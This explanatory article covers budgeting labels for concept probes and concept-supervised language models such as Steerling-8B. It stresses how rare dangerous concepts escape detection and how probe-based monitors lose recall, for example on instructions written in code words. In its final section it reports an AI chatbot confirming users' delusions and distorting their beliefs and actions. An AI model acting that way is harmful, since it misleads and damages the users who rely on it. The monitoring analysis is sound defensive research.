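# Dividing a limited labeling budget among thousands of concepts when supervising a model's internals

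## What is labeled when a model's internals are supervised, and what does a label cost?

Concept supervision is a family of methods for training or monitoring a language model's internal computations with labels that record which human-recognizable ideas a text contains. For example, a developer may want to detect that a chatbot is processing instructions for making a poison, using the numbers inside the model as well as the words it prints. Someone must first collect texts and decide whether each one contains such instructions. This is manageable for one concept and ten thousand texts. With thousands of concepts and billions of passages, developers can afford only a tiny share of these decisions, and the dangerous concepts are often the rarest. Research on how to divide the labels among concepts draws on survey sampling, active learning (in which a partly trained classifier picks the examples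 to label next) and methods for estimating rare events.

### Activations, concepts and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) studied Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. A 200-token passage in this model produces about 26 million numbers. Most of them mean little in isolation, since even single neurons seem to respond to several kinds of input (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*).

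A concept is a property that a passage either has or lacks, such as being about tax law. Concepts can be broad or narrow, and they need not be topics. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) count sports, sarcasm and a particular technique for training neural networks as concepts. They require that a domain expert with enough context be able to tell whether the concept is present in a text.

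A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation as input and predicts whether a concept is present. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each entry of the activation by its own weight, adds up the products and squeezes the sum into a value between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d·x_d + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The x's are the entries of the activation. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b. The probe raises an alarm if p exceeds a threshold the developer chose. Probes are much smaller than the models they monitor. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained two probes for a model with 7 billion parameters. One has 3,584 weights, and the other, which covers every layer, has 100,352.

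A successful probe is evidence that the activations carry information about the concept. As Sharkey and colleagues stress, it doesn't show that the model uses that information. Finding out whether it does takes experiments that alter the activations. If the probe serves as an alarm, its correlation with the concept may be enough, provided that the correlation holds on texts unlike those in the training set.

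### From a labeled passage to a training target

Nobody can look at 4,096 numbers and see tax law in them. Labelers therefore judge the text, and researchers transfer the judgment to the activations afterward. For the concept "ambition", Abdelwahab and colleagues went about it like this:

1. A labeler marks each text 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. "I aim to reach a million followers this year" counts as ambition; "I need the followers to see this" does not. The labeler here was a language model working from a written definition.
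2. The researchers run the text through the finished model and save the activations at one layer.
3. They reduce these to a single list of numbers, either by keeping the last token's activation, which reflects all the text before it, or by averaging over the tokens.
4. They attach the text's label to that list. This gives one training pair: an activation and a 0 or a 1.
5. They fit the probe's weights on 70 percent of the pairs and keep the rest for tuning and testing.

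The label is the value the probe should output. The usual penalty for a mismatch is cross-entropy, which is −log p when the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) when it is 0, where p is the probe's output. On a positive (a passage that has the concept), the penalty is 0.11 if the probe outputs 0.9 and 2.30 if it outputs 0.1. Training adjusts the probe's weights to lower the average penalty and does not change the language model.

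A label on a whole passage doesn't show where in the passage the concept occurs. Averaging over tokens gives them all equal weight, so one harmful sentence in a long harmless prompt can nearly vanish in the mean. Kramár, Engels and colleagues built detectors of cyberattack requests for Google's models and got better results on long prompts from probes that pick out the highest-scoring tokens (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026).

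Because a label describes a text, it can be reused when the model changes. Abdelwahab and colleagues rely on this. They build one dataset per concept and train a new probe on it for every new model, which takes little compute. Wu and Wei, however, list new labels among the costs of each new model. The kind of text being labeled may explain the difference. Labels on a fixed collection of human writing carry over to a new model, while labels on an old model's conversations may be a poor guide to what its successor writes.

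### Building concepts in, and checking descriptions

Probing starts from a finished model, but developers can also use labels to shape a model while it trains. In a concept bottleneck model, they reserve internal units for named concepts and route the model's predictions through those units. Each unit computes a single number. Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, this way, with additional unnamed units to capture what the named ones miss.

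Their labels apply to chunks of roughly 150 tokens (256 for mathematics and code), whereas a unit produces a value k for every token. To compare the two, they compute the probability that the concept occurs at least once in the chunk:

k_chunk = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…(1 − k_n)

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the chunk's probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 0.93. Cross-entropy then compares this probability with the chunk's label. One high-probability token is enough to match a positive label, and labelers don't have to mark which token it is. Steerling-8B learns by filling in hidden tokens, so its product includes only those tokens. A wrong label does more damage here than in probing because it changes the model itself, not just a detector attached to it.

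Labels are also used to check descriptions of units whose meaning nobody chose. A person or program proposes a description, such as "lizard", which is right if the unit is active on inputs that contain lizards and inactive on the rest. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, tested this on image models by correlating the unit's activation on every image with the presence or absence of the concept. One run of the network gives the activations, but having three human raters label every image would have cost about $600 for a single unit and description. By choosing the images more cleverly and combining the ratings better, they cut the cost of their whole study from $108,000 to $720.

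The same imbalance appears with text and machine labelers. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports costs of about $5 for having a language model write descriptions of 540 units and about $45 for scoring those descriptions against examples.

### Prevalence, precision and recall

Suppose that a probe for one concept runs over 10,000 passages, and that 100 of them have the concept.

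| | Has the concept | Lacks the concept | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alarm | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| No alarm | 20 | 9,780 | 9,800 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of passages that have the concept, here 100 of 10,000, or 1 percent. Recall is the share of those positives that the probe catches, 80 of 100, or 80 percent. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, 80 of 200, or 40 percent. Accuracy is a poor guide for rare concepts because a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99 percent of the passages correctly, while this probe classifies 98.6 percent correctly.

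The same probe has lower precision when the concept is rarer. The probe in the table raises an alarm on 1.2 percent of negatives, the passages that lack the concept. In a collection of 10 million passages with only 100 positives, it would catch 80 of them and raise about 121,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in 1,500 would be correct. A higher threshold reduces the false alarms but usually lowers recall. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by minimizing a weighted sum of missed attacks and false alarms, with the heaviest weight on false alarms over harmless traffic.

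### Why labels cost more than probes

A monitored model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra work is running the probe. Kramár and colleagues put the cost of their best probes at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of a language model doing the same classification. Training is usually cheap too. In *ReProbe* (2025), which uses probes to check step-by-step reasoning, fitting one probe to 32,000 examples took about 4 GPU-hours, or about $12 if a GPU-hour costs $3. Labeling those examples cost about $200. Long texts are an exception. Kramár and colleagues found that training directly on long prompts raised their training costs more than tenfold.

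Human labels are expensive. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, blame the "enormous human cost" of labeling for the limited scale of models supervised in this way. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, paid crowdworkers $416 to decide whether each of 5,000 German TikTok comments was hostile to immigrants, or 8.3 cents per comment. The median comment in that corpus has 14 words; a passage of 100 to 250 tokens takes longer to read. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers decided whether "they" refers to one person or several, at 41 cents per example. The cost per usable example was 93 cents, because the researchers paid all the workers but kept the answers of only some.

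Model labels cost far less than human labels, but their prices vary widely. Hakimi and colleagues paid about a tenth of a cent per comment for labels from GPT-5.2. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) lists prices from $0.00002 to $0.28 per prediction, a 14,000-fold range. The savings can be much smaller with the most expensive models. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports a cost per example of £0.41 for three crowdworkers, about $0.36 for GPT-5.2 Pro, and at most a quarter of a cent for a model run on the researchers' own hardware.

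The cost of a label can also be estimated from a model's token prices. OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Sol, and $10 and $50 for the stronger GPT-6 Astra. At these prices, a label that requires a 200-token passage, a 100-token question and a 5-token answer costs $0.00065 with Sol and $0.00325 with Astra. If the model first writes 500 tokens of reasoning, the cost rises to about $0.006 with Sol and $0.028 with Astra.

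At a tenth of a cent each, labels for a single common concept are often not scarce. Hakimi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label their entire pool of 25,974 comments for $28, and classifiers trained on those labels beat classifiers trained on the smaller set of human ones. But model labelers make mistakes, so their labels still need to be checked against human ones. Abdelwahab and colleagues revised the instructions to their model labeler until it agreed with human labels on more than 90 percent of at least 360 examples. Repeating that check for 1,000 concepts would take 360,000 human labels, or about $30,000 at the TikTok rate, before any large-scale labeling began. The number of possible labels also grows with the number of concepts multiplied by the number of passages.

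### The table of passages and concepts

Labels can be arranged in a table with a row for every passage and a column for every concept. Each label fills one cell by answering a yes-or-no question about that passage and that concept.

| Passage | Tax law | Sarcasm | Gardening | Making a poison |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Letter from a tax office | yes | ? | ? | no |
| Forum post about roses | ? | no | yes | ? |
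| Joke about income tax | yes | yes | ? | ? |
| Page of a chemistry textbook | ? | ? | no | ? |

A question mark means that the label is missing, so the concept could be present or absent. This matters because many labelers list only the concepts they notice. Madsen and colleagues used such lists to train the automatic labeler in Atlas, their system for marking concepts in training text. They treated a concept missing from a list as unlabeled rather than absent.

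Labeling every text for every concept quickly becomes impractical. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) worked with a dataset of 560,000 texts and 476 concepts. Asking a language model about one text and one concept per call would have taken 266,560,000 calls. Labeling 1,000 texts with a small open model took them 8.8 hours. At that pace, all 560,000 would have taken more than 200 days. They instead scored the texts with a faster measure of similarity between text and concept.

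As a running example, suppose a developer has a pool of 10 million unlabeled passages, a list of 1,000 concepts and a budget of 1 million labels. These figures are chosen for easy arithmetic.

| Concepts | Number | Prevalence | Positives per concept | Positives in the group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Common | 900 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 90,000,000 |
| Uncommon | 90 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 900,000 |
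| Dangerous | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 1,000 |

The table has 10 billion cells, and the budget covers one in 10,000 of them, an average of 1,000 labels per concept. At a tenth of a cent per label, those labels cost $1,000, and labeling the whole table would cost $10 million. At the crowdworkers' 8.3 cents per label, the costs are $83,000 and $830 million. Ten times the budget would still leave 99.9 percent of the cells empty. Labeling every cell would produce about 91 million "yes" labels, only 1,000 of them for the ten dangerous concepts combined.

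## How did one project label 1.5 trillion tokens with 33,000 concepts?

Guide Labs, which trained Steerling-8B, had a much larger table. It wanted to label 1.5 trillion tokens of text, or about 11 billion passages, and its final list had 33,732 labels, so the full table has about 3.7 × 10^14 cells. Filling it would cost about $370 billion at the tenth of a cent per label that Hakimi and colleagues paid for GPT-5.2.

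The company instead had a large model describe a small sample of the text. It turned the descriptions into a list of concepts and trained a small model, the annotator, to label the rest of the text with those concepts. The company calls this system Atlas.

| Step | Starts from | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 6.6 million documents | 44 million passages |
| Tagging | 44 million passages | about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct |
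| Clustering | 14 million distinct tags | 80,000 clusters |
| Filtering | 80,000 clusters | about 62,600 clusters |
| Merging | about 62,600 clusters | about 33,600 concepts |
| Training | 2.3 million passages | an annotator with 0.6 billion parameters |
| Labeling | about 11 billion passages | a list of concepts for each passage |

### From documents to concepts

Madsen and colleagues began without a list of concepts to ask yes-or-no questions about, so they first had Mistral-Small-3.1, an open model with 24 billion parameters, write 10 to 15 short tags for each passage. The model followed a form with four to six fields. For web text, the fields covered the main topic, purpose, tone and minor details, while the form for mathematics also covered proof techniques. The tags for a passage about catching rare Pokémon included "gaming", "how-to" and "random-generation".

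One call to the model produced all the tags for a passage, so the cost depended on the number of passages, not the number of concepts. *Atlas* (Monson, Azim and Adebayo, 2025) describes coverage as a higher priority than precision at this stage. Later steps can merge tags that mean the same thing, but they can't recover a concept that the model never tagged.

The next task was to group tags that express the same idea in different words. The team converted each distinct tag into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that is similar for phrases with similar meanings. They then clustered the embeddings with k-means. This algorithm places a chosen number of centers among the embeddings, then repeatedly assigns each embedding to its nearest center and moves each center to the average of its assigned embeddings. "Missing pet" and "missing dog" should end up in the same cluster.

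Too few clusters would lump unrelated ideas together, and too many would split single ideas apart. The team tried numbers from 100 to 100,000 and settled on 80,000, by which point the clusters' coherence had stopped improving much. Mistral scored coherence on a 10-point scale, and the team kept only clusters that scored at least 9 for tags near the center, 8 for tags drawn at random and 7 for tags at the edge. This removed 17,443 clusters, or 22 percent. Mistral then named the remaining clusters, and repeatedly merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts.

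These steps can lose rare ideas. K-means assigns every tag to a cluster, and the clusters contain 175 distinct tags on average, so a handful of tags about one nerve agent may join a broad cluster on toxic chemicals. If their cluster fails the coherence test, they produce no label.

### How Atlas favors rare concepts

Guide Labs deliberately spread its effort unevenly, beginning with the choice of documents. It took roughly a million from each of several kinds of source, including web pages, academic writing, mathematics, code, and questions with answers. In the corpus that later trained Steerling-8B, by contrast, 93 percent of documents are web text or machine-written rephrasings of it, and 0.3 percent come from dedicated mathematics sources. Balancing the sources therefore raised the share of mathematics more than fiftyfold.

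That helps with concepts, such as proof techniques, that are concentrated in small sources. It hurts with concepts spread thinly across the web, because web text shrank to a fifth of the sample or less. Whether it helps or hurts with a dangerous concept depends on where people write about that concept.

To train the annotator, the team built a reservoir of about 2.9 million of the 44 million tagged passages by collecting a minimum number of examples for each concept. Madsen and colleagues don't give the minimum, but the reservoir could greatly increase the number of examples of rare concepts. The dangerous concept in the running example occurs in one of every 100,000 passages, so the 44 million would contain about 440 positives. A random draw of 2.9 million would keep about 29 of them, while the reservoir could keep all 440, or 15 times as many.

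However, the selection depends on the tags. If Mistral tagged only 50 of the 440 passages, the selection can favor those 50 but treats the other 390 like any other passages. The reservoir also remains very uneven. In a sample of 2.93 million passages, the team counted 12.2 million passage-concept pairs, an average of about 360 passages per concept. But frequent concepts can appear tens of thousands of times in the reservoir, so many others must have far fewer than 360.

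Finally, the team trained the annotator with rarity-weighted sampling, which shows it passages with rare labels more often. This stops common concepts from dominating the updates to its weights, but it adds no new examples. If the annotator sees the same 30 passages ten times each, it may learn their accidental features along with the concept.

### Running the annotator on everything

The annotator is built on Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, an open model that turns a passage into an embedding, which is a list of 1,024 numbers. Each content concept has its own list of the same length. The annotator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and a high sum means the concept probably applies. Simpler classifiers assign about 80 labels for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 that the team calls alignment-relevant.

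With this design, each additional concept takes little extra compute. Reading a 150-token passage takes roughly 90 billion multiplications, about one per parameter per token. Comparing the result with all 33,606 content concepts takes another 34 million, less than a thousandth as many. Mistral is 40 times the annotator's size, and tagging the whole corpus with it would have required 250 times as many calls as tagging the sample.

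The annotator's training treated missing labels as unknown, apart from occasional negatives that the team generated artificially. In use, the annotator must decide whether each label applies. Each of the four groups of labels has its own score threshold and its own limit on labels per passage. A faint topic can therefore go unlabeled in a passage with many stronger ones. The alignment-relevant labels have a separate limit, so topics can't displace them.

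### From passage labels to token activations

Steerling-8B's training compares each passage label with the probability that the concept occurs at least once in the passage. The derivative of the resulting penalty shows how a passage-level label can train the model on individual tokens.

Let k_t be the probability at token t, z_t the raw score from which the model computes it, and K the combined probability for the passage. A small increase in z_t changes the penalty at these rates:

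- if the label is present: −k_t × (1 − K) / K
- if the label is absent: k_t

Training moves each score in the direction that lowers the penalty. A positive label therefore raises every token's score in proportion to its current probability, so the token with the highest probability gains most. With token probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, K is about 0.93, and the scores are pushed up by 0.008, 0.016 and 0.070. Early in training, no token's probability is much higher than the others. Over many passages, training repeatedly raises the tax law score for words such as "deduction". It also raises the score for "the" in those passages, but lowers it in the many passages without the label.

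When the annotator misses a concept, training pushes the model away from predicting it. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes any concept without a label as "unknown" rather than negative, but its penalty is ordinary cross-entropy, which counts every missing label as 0. The published formula for Steerling-8B does the same. If the annotator overlooks the concept in the example above, the third token gets a downward push of 0.9, about 13 times as strong as the upward push a correct label would have given it.

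Suppose the annotator catches 30 of every 100 passages about some concept, and nothing in the text distinguishes those it catches from those it misses. Steerling-8B then minimizes its average penalty by giving all 100 a probability of 0.3. An alarm with a lower threshold could still catch them. But if the annotator always misses one kind of passage, such as instructions written in code words, the model learns that the concept is absent from those passages.

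Labels also enter the model's computation directly. Early in training, the named units' values are unreliable, so Madsen and colleagues replaced them with the labels. They later reduced the replacement rate to half, then to zero in a shorter second phase of training. Additional units for unnamed concepts learn to represent what remains after subtracting the labeled concepts. When a label is missing, its concept stays in that remainder, so an unnamed unit may learn what the named unit was supposed to detect.

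Passage labels were too coarse for steering, which means adding a concept's direction to the model's activations to make it write about that concept. The team tested steering on 72 randomly chosen concepts after the first phase of training. Among the less frequent concepts, about a third of the units never became active, however strong the steering. The team thinks this happened because the model had never encountered steering during training. For the second phase, they prepared about 400 million tokens with labels on individual tokens, equal to 0.03 percent of the original training text, and trained the model to respond to steering. The average score for expressing the target concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2. They report no new figure for the less frequent concepts.

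### How well do the labels fit?

To check the labels, the team had a judge score samples from each stage from 1 to 5, where 1 means the concept is absent and 5 means it is central to the passage. Scores of 2 or higher counted as successes. Under the judge's instructions, a 2 covers concepts that are only "tangentially related" to the text or mentioned on the surface.

| What the judge scored | Pairs of passage and label | Average score | Passages whose labels average at least 2 |
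|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral's tags | 21.3 million | 3.62 | 99.9% |
| Concepts derived from the tags | 12.2 million | 3.50 | 99.7% |
| The annotator's labels on new passages | 4.93 million | 2.94 | 95.5% |

The last row matters most because it covers the annotator, which produced the labels that trained Steerling-8B. The annotator's average score is clearly lower than the tags' average, and the success rate is a lenient measure. For example, a passage whose four labels score 1, 1, 1 and 5 averages 2 and counts as acceptable, although three of the labels are wrong. Monson and colleagues had earlier reported scores mostly between 3.5 and 4.3 for the annotator, but on passages it had trained on.

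Mistral, which had written the tags and named the clusters, also served as the judge, so it may have overlooked the same things in both roles. People rated the tags and derived concepts on 50 passages and gave scores about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's, which suggests that Mistral isn't too lenient about ordinary concepts. The comparison provides almost no evidence about rare ones, because a random sample of 50 passages has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of including a concept that occurs in one of every 100,000 passages.

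Madsen and colleagues also averaged the annotator's scores for each concept. Those averages center near 3.3, higher than the average of 2.94 for all pairs. Frequent concepts count for more in the average for all pairs, so the annotator's frequent labels apparently fit worse than its rare ones. This is encouraging about the precision of the rare labels, but an annotator that assigned them only in obvious cases would produce the same pattern.

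Even the precision could be lower in the full corpus, because the 597,000 test passages came from the reservoir, where rare concepts are more common than in ordinary text. Suppose 90 percent of a rare label's assignments are correct in the reservoir, or nine correct assignments for each false one. If the concept is 15 times rarer in the corpus and the annotator's error rates stay the same, there will be only 0.6 correct assignments for each false one, and precision will fall to 37.5 percent.

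A separate study asked whether people recognize the concepts at all. A language model can invent a fluent name for a meaningless cluster, and another model may well approve it. The researchers chose 100 concepts, ten from each of the nine largest subject areas in their catalog and ten from the rest. For each concept, they listed the words with the highest lift:

lift = (how often the word appears in passages with the concept) / (how often it appears in all passages)

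Nine people saw only these words. They proposed a name for each list and rated how clearly the words pointed to a single concept. In their 303 responses, they rated the list as recognizable 55 percent of the time, borderline 27 percent and incoherent 17 percent.

In the second part, eight people rated candidate names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. The names from Atlas averaged 3.98 out of 5, and those written by people averaged 3.50. Names taken from similar but different concepts scored 2.72 or less, so the raters weren't approving everything. Atlas's names are evidently as good as human ones, at least for concepts like these. But nobody in the study looked at a passage, so the results don't show whether the labels are on the right texts.

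### Dangerous concepts

The Atlas list reflects what its source texts discuss. Science accounts for 38 percent of the concepts, technology and the social sciences for 15 percent each, and medicine for 8 percent. More than 3,700 concepts belong to analysis, geometry and algebra. No step in building this part of the list gave a subject extra weight for being dangerous.

The eight alignment-relevant labels are the exception. The team wrote them itself and had a language model choose among them for each passage. With so few labels, one question can cover the whole list, and the annotator can learn all eight from the same passages. But eight labels can't distinguish many kinds of danger. Content concepts may fill some of the gaps, since a list with thousands of scientific topics probably includes some chemistry and biology relevant to weapons. However, a unit for a broad chemistry topic would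 also respond to much harmless text.

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) demonstrates one case in which a prompt leads Steerling-8B to write instructions for explosive devices. The company identifies the concepts that contributed to the output and suppresses them while the model writes. People already knew this output was harmful and could look for the concepts behind it. A monitor has to raise an alarm before anyone has examined the text, so its usefulness depends on recall, the share of harmful outputs it catches.

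Neither Madsen and colleagues nor Monson and colleagues report the recall of any concept label, rare or common. The relevance scores don't measure recall, because they cover only labels that the annotator assigned. If 1,000 passages contained instructions for making a poison and the annotator correctly marked 50, all 50 labels could score 5 for relevance, but recall would be only 5 percent. The only recall figure in the Steerling-8B paper, 96.8 percent, is for a tool that searches training text. It is the share of test queries for which the tool's top ten results included the query passage itself.

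Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B*, the announcement of the model, reports an average AUC of 96.2 percent for detecting concepts in new text. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. The running example has 10 million passages and only 100 positives for each dangerous concept. If that figure held for such a concept, the average positive would rank below 3.8 percent of the negatives, or about 380,000 passages, and labelers working down the ranking would have to read all of those first.

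The other figure, 0.002, is the average cross-entropy between Steerling-8B's concept probabilities and the labels on new text. Nearly all the cells in this average are empty, so even an uninformative model scores well. The annotator's test passages had about 8 scored labels each. If that is typical, assigning every label a probability of 8 in 33,732, regardless of the text, would also score about 0.002.

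The team avoided relying on the standard measures because, when labels are incomplete, a correct prediction on an unlabeled passage counts as a false alarm, which makes precision look worse than it is. Recall is less affected. The test passages include known positives that the annotator never trained on, and the share of these it recovers could be computed for each label without any confirmed negatives. This would probably overstate recall, because the known positives are the ones Mistral managed to tag, and those may be the easiest to recognize. The rarest concepts might also have too few known positives to give a meaningful percentage.

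## Why do random samples miss rare concepts?

The simplest way to get labels for a concept is to draw passages at random from the pool and ask a labeler whether each one contains the concept. If the concept is rare, almost every passage in the pool is a negative, so the sample usually has no positives. The probability of this depends only on the number of labels n and the concept's prevalence p.

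### The chance of finding a positive

Each randomly drawn passage is positive with probability p, so n labels yield np positives on average. In the running example, which averages 1,000 labels per concept, this gives 10 positives for a common concept, 1 for an uncommon concept and 0.01 for a dangerous one.

A single label comes back negative with probability 1 − p. The draws are independent, so these probabilities multiply:

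P(no positives) = (1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

A dangerous concept that appears in 1 of every 100,000 samples has only about a 1 percent chance of appearing at all in 1,000 random samples (1 − 0.99999^1000 ≈ 0.01). If the developer uses 1,000 labels on each of the ten dangerous concepts, there is about a 90 percent chance that all 10,000 answers are "no".

A 95 percent chance of at least one positive requires about 3/p labels, because the chance of finding none is then about e^(−3), or 0.05. For one dangerous concept, that is 300,000 labels, or 30 percent of the whole budget, and they yield three positives on average.

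| | Common (1 in 100) | Uncommon (1 in 1,000) | Dangerous (1 in 100,000) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average positives in 1,000 labels | 10 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Chance of at least one positive in 1,000 labels | 99.996% | 63% | 1% |
| Labels for a 95% chance of at least one | 299 | 2,995 | 300,000 |
| Average number of labels to find ten | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Labels to estimate prevalence to within 20% (one standard error) | 2,475 | 24,975 | 2,500,000 |

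A sample without positives is nearly useless for training a probe. When every label is 0, the probe minimizes its loss by giving every passage a probability close to 0, so it doesn't learn to detect the concept. The sample also can't be used to check a description of a unit, because the correlation that Oikarinen and colleagues use for this divides by the standard deviation of the labels, which is zero when all the labels are the same.

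Spreading the labels more evenly over the pool doesn't solve this. In *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts*, Coleman, Chou and colleagues (2020) worked with 611 concepts in images, the rarest of which occurred in one in 50,000 training examples. They tried a method that picks examples so that every part of the pool has a labeled example nearby, and it never beat random sampling. A rare concept takes up very little of the pool, so even coverage gives it very few labels.

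The formulas also assume that the developer draws passages one at a time from the whole pool. Drawing whole documents is often more convenient, but positives tend to cluster in the same documents. Suppose every document has ten passages and the 100 positives for a dangerous concept fill ten documents. A sample of 30,000 documents contains 300,000 passages, but it has only a 26 percent chance of including any of those ten documents. Such a sample still contains three positives on average, but most samples contain none and the rest contain at least ten.

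### When a sample has no positives

If a developer labels a random sample of 1,000 passages and finds no positives, the concept may still be present at a low prevalence. A sample of that size would almost never miss a concept with a prevalence of 1 percent, but it would miss one with a prevalence of 0.3 percent about 5 percent of the time, and one with a prevalence of 0.001 percent about 99 percent of the time.

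The usual convention is to rule out any prevalence that would have produced an empty sample less than 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p gives the rule of three:

95 percent upper limit on prevalence ≈ 3/n

If 1,000 randomly sampled examples include no positives, the 95 percent upper limit on the concept's frequency is about 0.3 percent, or 30,000 positives in a pool of 10 million. The dangerous concept has only 100. A sample with no positives would be about as likely if the pool had none, and only slightly less likely if it had 1,000.

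More labels lower the limit but don't bring it to zero. If 300,000 labels contained no positives, the limit would be 1 in 100,000, or 100 passages in the pool. To rule out a single positive with 95 percent confidence, the developer would have to label 95 percent of the pool, because the chance that a random sample includes any particular passage equals the share of the pool sampled.

The rule of three gives 95 percent confidence for one concept at a time. Across 1,000 concepts, a 5 percent error rate can produce as many as 50 wrong upper limits on frequency, on average. A developer who wants 95 percent confidence that all 1,000 limits hold can allow each one an error rate of only 0.005 percent. The 3 in the formula then becomes −ln(0.00005), or about 10, so finding no positives in 1,000 labels supports an upper limit of about 1 percent instead of 0.3 percent.

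Labelers also miss positives. If a labeler recognizes only half of them, a sample without a "yes" gives an upper limit of about 6/n on the concept's frequency, twice the limit for a labeler who catches every positive. If the labeler never recognizes some form of the concept, such as instructions in code words, the sample sets no limit on that form. The limit also applies only to the pool that was sampled, so a developer who finds no poison instructions in web pages still doesn't know how often users ask a chatbot for them.

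### Estimating how common a concept is

Finding one positive shows that a concept occurs, but gives only a rough idea of how often. The natural estimate of prevalence is the number of positives divided by n. Its standard error, the typical size of its random error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p expresses the error as a share of the prevalence itself:

relative standard error = √((1 − p)/(np))

For a rare concept, 1 − p is almost 1, so the relative error is about one divided by the square root of the expected number of positives. Accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on the number of positives in the sample. Reducing the error to 20 percent takes 25 positives. Finding that many takes about 2,500 labels for a common concept and 2.5 million for a dangerous one, which would cost $2.50 and $2,500 at a tenth of a cent per label. The labels for the dangerous concept would cost more than $200,000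 at the TikTok crowdworkers' rate of 8.3 cents each.

The formula is for an infinite pool, but 2.5 million passages are a quarter of this one. If the developer never drew the same passage twice and wanted to know only about these 10 million passages, 2 million labels would be enough. If the pool stands in for future traffic, the 2.5 million figure applies.

Even then, an estimate misses by more than one standard error about a third of the time. Getting within 20 percent of the true value with 95 percent confidence takes about 96 positives. The pool contains only 100 positives, so random sampling would require labeling nearly the whole pool. Sampling likely positives more often, then weighting the results to correct for the unequal chances of selection, can require far fewer labels.

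When a concept is rare, a labeler's wrong "yes" answers can outnumber the right ones. If a labeler wrongly answers "yes" for one negative in 1,000, then 2.5 million labels for a dangerous concept would include about 2,500 false positives and 25 true ones, and the estimated prevalence would be about a hundred times too high. Oikarinen and colleagues found that crowdworkers judging images had a 13 percent error rate. At that rate, 1,000 labels for a dangerous concept would include about 130 positives, almost certainly all false. A developer can have a more careful labeler recheck every "yes", which adds few labels if the first labeler is accurate but many if it isn't.

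### Sampling until enough positives turn up

Since accuracy depends on the number of positives, a developer can fix that number in advance and let the number of labels vary. In this method, called inverse sampling, the developer labels randomly drawn passages one by one and stops at the kth positive. If a fraction p of passages are positive, each positive takes 1/p labels on average, so finding k of them takes k/p on average.

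Finding ten positives takes, on average, 1,000 labels for a common concept and a million, the entire budget, for a dangerous one. The actual number varies a lot, so a million labels would produce at least ten positives for a dangerous concept only 54 percent of the time. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes almost 1.6 million labels. Finding ten positives for every concept on the list would take 11.8 million labels on average, 10 million of them for the ten dangerous concepts.

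Inverse sampling, which means labeling until a set number of positives (k) has been found, is useful when the developer doesn't know the prevalence beforehand. A fixed sample of 2,500 labels is about right for a common concept but far too small for a rare, dangerous one, whereas stopping at the tenth positive gives a relative error of roughly a third for both. Because the sample always ends on a positive, the plain share of positives is too high on average. The standard correction is to estimate prevalence as (k − 1)/(N − 1), where N is the number of labels used. If the tenth positive is label 800,000, the estimate is 9/799,999, or about 1.1 in 100,000.

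If the pool holds fewer than k positives, a developer using inverse sampling will label all of it and still fall short. In practice, the developer has to set a maximum number of draws, and one who reaches it without a positive has only the rule of three to bound how common the concept is. Inverse sampling determines when to stop drawing, but it doesn't make the next draw more likely to be positive. Search methods that start from known examples are meant to do that.

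### How rare is dangerous content in real traffic?

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, to find those that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations and a larger model graded the rest. In 0.076 percent of all conversations, or about one in 1,300, the larger model found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would have about an even chance of including at least one of these.

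Signs that a user had actually taken a distorted action, such as regret over sending a message Claude had written, appeared in 0.018 percent of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 270. The 95 percent confidence interval, 0.016 to 0.021 percent, roughly matches the standard error formula, which gives a relative error of about 6 percent for 270 cases. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about two cases on average.

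The interval accounts only for sampling error, and errors by the graders may well be larger. The screening model kept almost 90 percent of the conversations with moderate or severe signs, so some cases never reached the larger model. More than 95 percent of the larger model's grades were within one level of a human's. But that standard counts a "severe" as agreement when the human chose "moderate", so the agreement rate is weak evidence that the figures for severe cases are accurate.

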